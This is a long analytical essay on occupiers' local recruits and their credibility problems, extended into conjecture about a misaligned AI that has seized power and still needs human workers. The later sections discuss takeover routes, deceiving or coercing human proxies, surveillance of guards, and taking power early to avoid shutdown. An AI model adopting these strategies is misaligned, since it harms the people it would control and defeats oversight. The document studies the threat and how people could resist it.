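A patron can't easily make a credible commitment to protect its local recruits. By the time it wants to leave, protecting them may mean losing its own soldiers or taking in refugees, and the recruits have little left to offer in return. Even an honest patron has trouble being believed, because a dishonest one would make the same promises. The American officers who recruited Afghan soldiers may well have been sincere, but a later president could decide otherwise.

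The patron can try to make its promise harder to break by giving recruits citizenship, putting them in its regular army, or writing a right of evacuation into law. France did roughly the opposite with the harkis when it hired them by the day and opposed giving them their own formation.

The patron can also reduce s, the danger to recruits after it leaves. In the example, r was 30% and s was 20%, so the danger from abandonment was 6%. A patron that cannot reduce r could still cut that danger to 1.5% by reducing s to 5%, perhaps by preparing a safe place for its recruits to go. But planning an evacuation suggests that the patron expects to need one. If the plan convinced recruits that r had doubled to 60%, the danger would be 3%, still half of what it was. On these invented figures, the plan is worthwhile even though it frightens recruits. The proposal to move Gaza's militiamen to New Rafah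 involves the same trade-off, and the militiamen would also have to believe that the city will be built.

The loyalists did well after Britain left Kenya in December 1963. They had already gained when the colonial government redistributed and registered land, and Kikuyu had needed a certificate of loyalty to vote in the 1957 election. Branch argues that loyalists went on to dominate the independent state. Its first leader, Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned as a Mau Mau organiser, urged Kenyans to forget the past. A Home Guard member in 1954 could not have foreseen this, but Britain's departure did not endanger men like him, because by then they held land and office.

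### Leaving recruits exposed on purpose

It would be natural to assume that a patron always wants to protect its recruits. Dasgupta (2009), in *Paramilitary Groups*, argues that successful governments often hold back protection for a time. His model has three steps:

1. **Recruit.** The government arms local people openly. Who they are matters little as long as the insurgents come to see them as enemies.
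2. **Withdraw.** It stands back while the two sides fight. Attacks on the recruits and their families give them reasons of their own to go on fighting.
3. **Renegotiate.** If the recruits are winning, the government offers the insurgents a peace deal and then disarms the recruits, pays them off or takes them into the police. If they are losing, as Dasgupta thinks is more common, the army returns, strengthens them, and the cycle starts again.

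Kalyvas's most striking case is Algeria in the 1990s, where the government, by then Algerian, was fighting Islamist rebels. Its army cleared villages south of Algiers and armed self-defence groups called Patriots. The most radical rebels, the Armed Islamic Group, massacred the Patriots' families and sometimes whole villages. The army did not step in forcefully, and Kalyvas found in his study of the massacres that the government had deliberately let the insurgents concentrate in the area. The survivors wanted revenge, and the Armed Islamic Group became isolated where it had recently ruled. A more moderate rebel army declared a ceasefire in 1997.

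In Punjab, the police chief K. P. S. Gill armed village committees from 1992 without giving them direct protection, and Sikh insurgents attacked the members and their families. Gill then took many members into the police, along with their sons, whom the insurgents would otherwise have tried to recruit.

Dasgupta also claims that such groups are rarely the first to defect. Once a group has openly taken the government's weapons, the rebels will distrust it until it hands over its weapons and its organisation. Only people who really oppose the rebels tend to volunteer to take those weapons. He thinks relations with the government usually break down because the government has changed its aims.

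A government can also lose control of the militias it encourages. Colombia's government never managed to disarm the groups it had encouraged to fight left-wing guerrillas. Drug money made the groups independent, and in the 1980s they murdered leading members of a new party that had come out of peace talks with the guerrillas.

All this is hard to apply to occupiers, because in Algeria, Punjab and Colombia the government was fighting in its own country. It could stand back for a year without anyone thinking it was about to leave, whereas a foreign army that stands back looks as if it is preparing to go. Afghan soldiers who lost their air support in 2020 did not become more committed to fighting the Taliban, because they could see that the Americans were not coming back.

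The only foreign patron among Dasgupta's cases is the United States in Iraq, and he accepts that it had no such plan. He argues that American support strengthened Shia militias until they began to win the civil war against the Sunnis, who then turned to the Americans for help. This probably helps explain why so many Sunnis in Baghdad joined the Awakening in 2007. It explains less about how the Awakening started in Anbar, where hardly any Shias lived and the tribes' main enemy was al-Qaeda in Iraq.

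Dasgupta also seems to overstate how hard it is for recruits to defect. He calls the line between them and the rebels "unbreachable", but that is true only if the rebels refuse to let anyone cross back. Many harkis paid dues to the FLN while serving France, and Afghan soldiers made their own terms with the Taliban by handing over the weapons and posts that Dasgupta says rebels demand. The rebels' own choices may have mattered more than anything their opponents did, since the Armed Islamic Group massacred families while the Taliban offered soldiers bus fares.

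### Did local forces break first?

If local forces are the weak point, they should sometimes break while their patron is still willing and able to stay. The table shows the order of events in the three main cases. The Sons of Iraq appear twice because they had two patrons.

| Local force and patron | Patron decided to leave or began to lose | Local force broke | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harkis, France | Offered self-determination in September 1959 and opened peace talks in May 1961 | Early 1962 | After |
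| French police, Germany | Allied landings in June 1944 | August 1944 | After |
| Sons of Iraq, United States | Agreed in 2008 to leave by the end of 2011 | Between 2010 and 2013, depending on the place | After the decision, but partly before the last troops left |
| Sons of Iraq, Iraqi government | Lost Mosul in June 2014 | As above | Before |

Three of the four rows favour the view that the weak point is the patron's promise. The death rates do too. Afghan forces lost about 3.5% of their strength a year and held until the Americans were leaving. Irish constables lost 1.5% in their worst year, and most stayed until Britain disbanded them. The harkis lost 0.8% a year and held until France was negotiating its exit. Awakening members, whose patrons were one that had set a date for leaving and one that many of them had recently fought, lost about 0.3% a year between 2009 and 2012 and fell apart.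 If killings broke local forces by themselves, this order would be hard to explain. (The comparison is a rough one, because Afghan soldiers mostly died in combat, while many Awakening members died at home, and the Islamic State picked out their leaders.)

This view can also explain cases where the killings worked, because recruits can take each death as a sign that the patron cannot or will not protect them. The Islamic State made that point openly in its handbill about Abu Risha. The patron's reasons for leaving often have little to do with its recruits, as with France in Algeria.

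Those who think local forces are the weak point can reasonably reply that the date of the final collapse is the wrong thing to measure. An occupier needs its recruits for their local knowledge, and it can lose access to that knowledge long before they desert. The Irish police were still on the payroll when they could no longer find out what was happening in the villages. South Vietnam's informers stopped reporting while its army was growing. An occupier that has lost its sources finds fewer insurgents and takes more casualties, and eventually its leaders decide that the war isn't worth fighting. The local forces then break only after the patron has decided to leave, even though the damage to them was the reason for that decision. Even Afghanistan could fit this pattern, because years of heavy Afghan losses helped persuade Washington that the war could not be won, and so helped bring about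 the Doha agreement.

The fourth row is the best direct evidence for this view. Iraq's government had no plan to leave its own country, and its Sunni guard forces collapsed before it lost Mosul. But its promises to them were also very unreliable, so the case distinguishes between the two explanations less well than one might expect from the dates.

On balance, whole forces seem to collapse more because they stop trusting the occupier's promise to stay than because their recruits are attacked. Attacks on recruits seem to better explain why an occupier can no longer find its enemies. No large force in these cases broke from killings alone while it still trusted the occupier to stay. Ireland came closest, since many policemen resigned before Britain had announced any departure.

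### What so few cases can show

The three wars disprove the claim that an occupation always falls because its local forces break first, and Kenya disproves the claim that recruits always suffer when the patron leaves. The wars cannot show how much the promise mattered compared with the killings, because they also differed in terrain, religion, foreign support and much else.

All three cases ended with the foreign patron gone, which is partly why people remember what happened to its recruits. A fair comparison would also include wars in which the patron stayed and the local forces held together, such as Turkey's war against the PKK. Peić's data include many such wars, but they record who won, not when each militia collapsed.

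The dates in the table are also less certain than they look. If France decided to leave only when it signed the Évian Accords in March 1962, the desertions of that January and February came before the decision. French policemen were stalling by 1943, a year before the landings, but Germany had already lost at Stalingrad. Anyone who knows how a war ended will be tempted to choose an early date for the decision that led to that outcome.

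Better evidence would be monthly records of how many recruits served, died and quit, and of what the patron had said about leaving. Gaza may provide some of it. Hamas has had trouble reaching the armed groups there, so, unlike in Iraq, the killings and the doubts about the patron's promise have not risen together. If the groups dissolve as soon as Israel sets a date for withdrawal, with few of their men dead, the promise will look decisive. If they hold together until Hamas can reach them, protection will look more important than recruits' expectations.

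## Would an AI that had seized control still need people to work for it?

The occupiers in the historical cases recruited local people because they had too few people of their own, and an AI that seized power would start with none. This section supposes that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, has taken control of a country or the whole world while people still do most of the physical work. Nothing like this has happened, so most of the argument is conjecture, though a few parts rest on researchers' measurements.

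Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She wrote this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026.

An AI might subdue humanity and still be unable to build robots that work more cheaply than people. It might know how to run a power station with robots but not have the robots, because it might gain control through computer networks, persuasion or threats much faster than anyone could build the factories. Cotra makes a similar point about an AI that is clever enough to look after itself but whose makers never gave it the machinery. If everyone suddenly died, it might not manage to build enough robots before the power grid failed.

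### Engineers, guards and officials

An AI ruler's most basic need would be for technical workers. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which depend on electricity, cooling, repairs and deliveries of spare parts. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. An AI that killed everyone under present conditions would therefore probably doom itself too.

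An AI would need coercive labour, meaning guarding, searching and arresting, if people tried to cut the power lines or refused to work. The force ratios used for past occupations give a rough idea of how many people this would take. At 2.3 police per 1,000 inhabitants, the ordinary American level, a world of 8 billion people would need about 18 million police. At the 20 per 1,000 that Britain reached in Malaya, it would need 160 million. Good surveillance might reduce these numbers, and an AI could take over existing police forces, as Germany did in France.

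The third need is political cover, which comes from officials whose orders people are used to obeying. Vichy's prefects provided it for Germany. An AI could rule openly through such people or hide behind them. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI advises a human puppet who has won an election. The police and engineers serving that puppet might not know that they were working for an AI, but they would still be human proxies, people who carry out tasks for an AI system, knowingly or not.

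An AI could probably replace the paperwork officials do sooner than the work of repair crews, because software can draft a decree long before a robot can climb a pylon in a storm. It is less clear whether people would obey a decree that no human official had signed.

### Why the need could last for years

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain the grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debated how soon this might happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra's informed guess was that it would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's was that it had less than a 10% chance of happening within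 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not yet very useful. She suspects that poor software holds them back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He also recalled visiting a company that made sidewalk delivery robots. The robots worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they still weren't.

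Even if robot production grew rapidly, making enough robots would take years. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, a figure Cotra uses loosely for current output, and double production every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. If production triples every year instead, they will reach 10 million in seven years and 100 million in the tenth. These totals assume that no robot wears out. If each robot lasts only a year and production doubles annually, about 5 million will be working in the tenth year, half the total made by then.

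Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. The number matters because an AI that needed only a few hundred people could probably find that many volunteers or coerce that many people.

Cotra and Lee also discussed an intermediate stage in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so scattered. Even if a machine in a Chilean mine does 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

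The chip industry could be the hardest part to replace. Cotra says that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, and that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know about particular machines is not written down, which makes a technician as hard to replace as a policeman who has spent ten years in one district.

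An AI would not lose all its human workers at once unless it killed them or they all refused to work. It could run on existing chips for some time, but it would need electricity throughout. So if an AI took control soon, it would need power workers most urgently and might need chip workers for the longest time.

### Why it could be short

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Yudkowsky had earlier said in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that an AI connected to the internet would probably begin by getting people to do things for it, because that is fast and easy. But because people are "glacially slow", he expected it to use them to build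 nanofactories, which make things from molecular parts, after which it would no longer need them.

Nobody has built such a factory. According to a Lawfare review of the book, it is also an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a route that uses more familiar machines. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, summarises it as connecting today's best robots to a data centre full of superintelligent AIs that control their movements. As an intermediate step, the AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. The online essay about robotic infrastructure includes a guess, with no supporting calculation, that an AI in control of one country would need around a year to build that infrastructure, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

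All these fast routes begin with human workers, so their proponents disagree with Lee more about how long an AI would need people than about whether it would need them. Cotra, too, thinks superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots by having people and robots do laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines.

The need could also fade gradually. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if all the people in it stopped working. She sets out three milestones:

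- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however little. No major industry has reached this point, so removing the people would still cut output by 100%.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills quickly, and that automating chip and power production would then mainly require making and installing enough machines. An AI ruler that had reached adequacy in that production could survive a general strike, though its output might collapse.

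An AI that took control in the near future would probably need human workers for years, because even optimistic rates of growth start from a small number of robots. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can. An AI that could choose when to take control would therefore have a reason to wait, because it would depend less on people each year. It might still act early if it expected its makers to shut it down or replace it.

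In a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He assumed that somebody would build the first such system around 2036, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies would have no bodies, so Karnofsky suggested that they could operate robots remotely and recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. They might recruit these allies through deception, threats, or a promise to treat them well once the AIs were in charge.

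### Hiring people and persuading them

RentAHuman, a service that opened in February 2026, lets AI systems post jobs for people and pay them for the work. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, the listings have included taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person, tasting a food product and assessing the quality of a high school in Haiti.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. Clients had posted 99 of them, or 32.7%, through channels meant for software, and the rest through the ordinary website. A person may have been directing the software, so this doesn't show that AI systems were acting on their own in a third of cases. Some of the website posts may have come from software controlling a browser. The site labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including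 every one that used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell what had hired them.

The median price was $25 per worker. Two weeks after opening, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications for 12,049 places. Clients had filled only about 295 of those places (2%). This is decent evidence that many people will apply for small jobs without knowing whether the client is human, but there is little evidence that AI systems can organise large amounts of work this way. There is even less evidence about jobs that would endanger the worker.

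An AI that needed guards or officials would have to win people over as well as pay them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

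The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and were paid to research the issues in advance. Some returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the non-political chats, and how much further AI moved it.

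| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also better at converting opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

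AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI limited to a human pace and length did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

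In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by about 21p. This is better evidence about behaviour than a change on a rating scale, but the participants were giving away small sums they had just received.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical importance of AI persuasion may therefore depend on how often people talk to AI, and an AI ruler could talk to each of its guards every day.

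The participants in these experiments were volunteers in paid online surveys who risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so the results don't show that an AI could persuade someone to join its police. Persuasion could raise W in the inequality for a recruit's decision if it convinced him that the work was worthwhile. It could also make him believe that the AI would stay in power, or that nobody would punish him later. But a recruit has other evidence about his chances, such as how many of his colleagues have been killed.

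### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to fight, make arrests and run offices for them, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of soldiers and officials for a small group or even one person. One commenter in an online discussion of their argument adds that anyone who tried this would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily have people control it at the same time.

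An AI that took power in this way would already have automated much of the work of controlling people by force. It might need few human guards, even if it still needed millions of people to keep the electricity on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies, without assuming a coup or even an AI that seeks power. It argues that governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. Security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Individual members can also refuse particular orders. As AI takes over more civilian and security work, governments will have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue,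 which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

Both arguments rest on historical reasoning, and neither measures how much the need for human cooperation has restrained rulers. The conduct of the French police under German occupation suggests that this restraint can be weak. They carried out the round-ups of July 1942 without any general refusal, and the Paris force went on strike only when Allied armies were approaching.

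No one can say when AI will be able to replace human police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance more pervasive and military units more autonomous, which would reduce the need for informers and soldiers. But surveillance alone is not enough to search a house or bring back a prisoner, and Israel still recruited Palestinians in Gaza even though it had drones.

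## Would an AI's dependence on people make the population decisive again?

An AI ruler that still needed people to run its power stations would be short of labour, as occupiers are, but it might be better informed than they are. In population-centric theory, civilians matter above all for what they know. If an AI could learn the same things from cameras and phones, it might need people's work without needing their goodwill. Nobody has observed an AI ruler, so any conclusion about one drawn from research on human governments is an inference by analogy.

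### Cameras instead of informers

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance gives dictators less reason to spend money on keeping people content. People hide their hostility to a dictator because showing it is dangerous, so without surveillance he cannot pick out the radicals who would organise a protest. Instead, he buys off the moderates with benefits such as public welfare, which leaves the radicals without followers. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

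Xu tested the argument on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 had not. Xu found that after 2005, counties in the prefectures that had finished spent 11.6% more on public security than they would have if their spending had followed the trend in the other counties. Earlier repression may have influenced which places got the system first, and a method that allows for this gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

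Welfare spending was about 31 million yuan per county below the level the comparison implied, while security spending was about 29 million yuan above its implied level. Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly. The extra security spending alone cannot explain the combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. In records of 4,531 detentions, the pilot counties averaged about 0.1 more political arrests a year than the others. The average county made only 0.13 a year, so political arrests nearly doubled. The gap had closed by 2017, but Xu could not tell whether that was because no dissidents were left to arrest or because they had learned to hide.

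Surveillance therefore seems to have let local governments do less to please the population. Security spending rose, however, so they still needed police.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial recognition prevents unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. Agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest, so comparing places with and without facial recognition would have been misleading. Instead, they used the weather, which police can't control. Certain weather conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere.

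Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition (by one standard deviation, a measure of how much places usually differ). The effect fell by half where there were also more cameras. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made a clear difference. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, narrowly missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in some versions of the analysis and meeting it in others. Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and more of their recruits worked at desks. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

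The political scientist Minxin Pei, who used local yearbooks to study China's surveillance system, thinks it relies mainly on people. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that general informants make up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The country has about 2 million uniformed police. Electronic surveillance can miss people who wear masks or leave their phones at home, so officials and informants still have to check where people on watch lists are. On sensitive dates, five people may watch one target. The watch lists cover slightly under 1% of the population, and Pei thinks the system could fail if another 1% began protesting.

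At China's ratios, a world of 8 billion people would need 56 to 88 million informants and about 11 million police. An AI could not count on finding them. Pei points out that governments can import Chinese equipment but not the party organisation that recruits the volunteers.

More recent work is similarly divided. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of watching people. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, though the spending shows more about what they hoped for than what they got. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* objects that software trained on the evasive and censored behaviour of frightened people keeps making false predictions. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue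 that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored.

An AI ruler could be much better at surveillance than any present government. It might compare what each person says to different listeners, and people might tell an AI assistant things they would never tell a policeman. Informers need protection because their neighbours can kill them, but surveillance devices cannot be intimidated. An AI that learned enough this way could gather information without protecting anyone, and the loop between protection and information would no longer matter. This is conjecture, but the Chinese evidence supports the weaker inference that surveillance reduces the number of informers a ruler needs and helps it against people who protest in public. Armed insurgents who hide are a harder problem, and Israel still recruited local people in Gaza despite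 its drones.

### Watching the agents

Even a ruler that knows whom to arrest needs somebody to make the arrest. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because an autocrat's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

Constant monitoring could make shirking harder. In the earlier example of a militia guarding a road, the patron saw only whether an attack had happened. Suppose that an AI tracks the patrols themselves. The men will then patrol if

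(m − f) × L ≥ c

where m is the chance that the AI catches them if they stay at home, f is the chance that it wrongly accuses them when they have patrolled, L is what they lose if it accuses them, and c is what the work costs them. If m is 90%, f is 5% and c is still $30 a month, L has to be only about $35 instead of $100. Men who patrol every night lose their bonus in one month out of 20 instead of one in five. These numbers are invented, and the formula is an extension of Padró i Miquel and Yared's reasoning that they did not make themselves.

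The formula also covers only what a sensor can detect. A camera can record that a guard walked past a house, but not that he recognised the man at the window and kept quiet. Some harkis pretended not to see guerrillas, and an AI could catch a guard doing this only if it already knew who the guerrilla was. Monitoring would therefore probably work best on guards whose local knowledge the AI no longer needed. It would work less well on a technician who said a repair would take a week, unless the AI understood the machine better than he did.

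Monitoring might do more to prevent mutiny than laziness. A ruler can usually replace one guard who refuses an order, so guards restrain it only when many refuse at once. They would find this hard to arrange if monitoring kept them from talking privately.

### Workers who do not know whom they serve

The Irish boycott tried to shame policemen, while the FLN and the Islamic State invited recruits to come back. Both methods depend on the recruit knowing what he has joined. Someone who thinks he is maintaining servers for an ordinary company has no reason to feel ashamed, and an offer of pardon would confuse him. RentAHuman's workers are already close to this position.

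Secrecy would also make it hard for insurgents to identify their targets, a problem occupiers usually have. If an AI's workers looked like everyone else and did not know their employer, their neighbours could not name them to the resistance. Attacks would hit many people who had nothing to do with the AI, and the victims' relatives might turn against the attackers.

Ignorance could also make workers easier to persuade to quit once they learned the truth. They would have sworn no loyalty and have no crimes to hide, so they would have little to fear from quitting. But a resistance movement would have to reach and convince them, and the AI might control their phones and argue better than the movement could.

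Under an AI that ruled openly, the stigma of collaboration would probably be weak for another reason. Nearly everyone might work for the AI in some way, and the power station that ran its data centres might also supply the local hospital. An engineer there could say that somebody had to keep things running, with more justification than most Vichy officials had.

### The leverage of a few

The chiefs and landlords in Robinson's account of empire mattered because other people obeyed them. An AI that mainly wanted technical work would have less use for such leaders. Cotra's guess is tens of millions of workers, and 40 million would be about 0.5% of the world's population.

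A small number of people can have a lot of leverage if their work is hard to replace. In late 1978, a strike by roughly 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah, whose government depended largely on oil revenue, left the country in January 1979. Millions of other Iranians were also protesting, so the strike does not show what the oil workers could have achieved alone.

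A small workforce would also need fewer guards. Suppose that each of the 40 million workers has three close relatives. Guarding all 160 million people at the Malayan ratio of 20 per 1,000 would take 3.2 million guards, while guarding the whole world at that ratio would take 160 million. The AI could house the workers in comfortable enclaves, where their families would be within its reach. Irish policemen lost their value when they withdrew into large barracks because they no longer knew what was happening in the villages, but a turbine technician does not need that knowledge to do the job.

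The rest of the population would keep some influence through these workers. Technicians need food, transport and people to train their successors. If Cotra's figure of tens of millions leaves out many of the farmers, drivers and teachers who support the technicians, the AI would depend on far more people than that.

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do their members' work. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that machines will soon have. If they are right, the last trained technicians could become more valuable for a few years, because nobody would be learning their jobs, and then quickly lose that value.

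### A patron that never goes home

An occupier's recruits fear that it will leave. An AI would have no home country to return to, and no election could replace it with a government that wanted to withdraw. But it would need people less as it built robots, and a guard who understood this would wonder what would happen to him once it no longer needed him. Like the occupier, the AI would therefore struggle to make a credible promise of lasting protection to its recruits.

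The inequality for a recruit's decision can describe this if r becomes the yearly chance that a machine takes over his job. Let s be the chance that the ruler, or someone seeking revenge, then kills him. Refusing to serve may not make him safe, because an AI that discards its guards might also discard everyone else. Let u be the chance that it kills him at that point if he has refused. He should serve if

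W > (q + r × (s − u)) × L

where W is still what he gains by serving, q the yearly chance that insurgents kill him, and L what he loses by dying. Keep q at 0.75% and s at 20%, as before, and suppose that r starts at 5% and doubles every year. The table shows what share of L his gains have to exceed.

| Year | r | Refusing is safe (u = 0) | Refusing is as dangerous (u = 20%) | Refusing is more dangerous (u = 25%) |
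|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.75% | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.75% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 20% | 4.75% | 0.75% | −0.25% |
| 4 | 40% | 8.75% | 0.75% | −1.25% |

If refusing is safe, the AI starts as a much better patron than the occupier in the earlier example, where the figure was 6.75%, but becomes a worse one in the fourth year. A man whose W is 5% of L would serve for three years and then stop. If refusing gives him no protection, the prospect of replacement does not deter him. If the ruler is likely to spare its servants and kill the rest, he should eventually be willing to work without pay.

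An AI's proxies might not desert one by one out of the fear of abandonment that helped to break the harkis. A harki could have avoided the FLN's revenge by never joining. Under an AI that had no use for people, someone who refused alone would suffer for it and remain in the same danger. If all the workers refused together, they might stop the AI from building their replacements. The values are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as refusing does not make one person much safer.

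An AI that meant to keep its promise could try to put itself at risk if it broke the promise, for instance by leaving people in control of part of its electricity supply. Workers would then have some reason to trust it, but the AI would give up some of the independence that robots could bring.

### Refusal, strikes and amnesty

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political theorist Gene Sharp argued that every ruler depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. He thought a ruler's power comes from other people's work, skills and knowledge, and from their willingness to punish the disobedient. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and Sharp thought all of these could weaken, including fear, which depends on police who obey orders.

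Refusal has sometimes worked against an occupier. In 1942 Norway's German-backed government, under Vidkun Quisling, ordered teachers to join a new Nazi-led organisation. Between 8,000 and 10,000 of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers refused. The government arrested about 1,000 of them and sent about half of them to the Arctic, but it could not replace them, and it released them later that year.

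In the Ruhr in 1923, however, German railwaymen refused to run trains for the French and Belgian occupiers, who expelled many of them and brought in thousands of their own. Germany called off the resistance in September, partly because paying people not to work had helped to destroy its currency. An AI with many robots could replace workers who refused, much as France did, but one with few would be in Quisling's position.

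Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan found that success was much more likely when security forces defected. They argue that nonviolent campaigns make defection easier because they attract more people, including friends and relatives of the police, and do not threaten policemen's lives. In Serbia in October 2000, police ignored orders to fire on a crowd that some of them thought might include their children.

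These findings are weaker support for resisting an AI than the totals suggest. Security forces also defect because a campaign is already winning, as the Paris police did when Allied armies approached. Nonviolence had only a slight advantage in campaigns against occupation or for self-determination. Chenoweth later reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones. Sharp's argument applies to machines only while people have to build and repair them.

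Even so, strikes and amnesties seem better than violence for drawing workers away from an AI. A strike could deal with the problem in the table by letting workers refuse together, provided they could organise it under surveillance. An amnesty would make quitting safer, though unknowing proxies would need little forgiveness. Killing an engineer would deprive the population of skills it also needed, and give other engineers a reason to seek the ruler's protection. The Islamic State did break most of the Awakening by combining killings with pardons, but it was attacking armed men whose work it did not need.

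Strikes would also have serious drawbacks. An AI might have enough stored food and fuel to outlast the strikers, and a power cut could kill hospital patients before it stopped a well-supplied data centre. Workers might do better to refuse particular tasks, such as building robots or guarding prisoners, while keeping the water and electricity on.

All of this concerns a hypothetical ruler. People who work on AI today do not serve one, and nothing in the argument justifies threatening or harming them.

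### Full return, limited return or none

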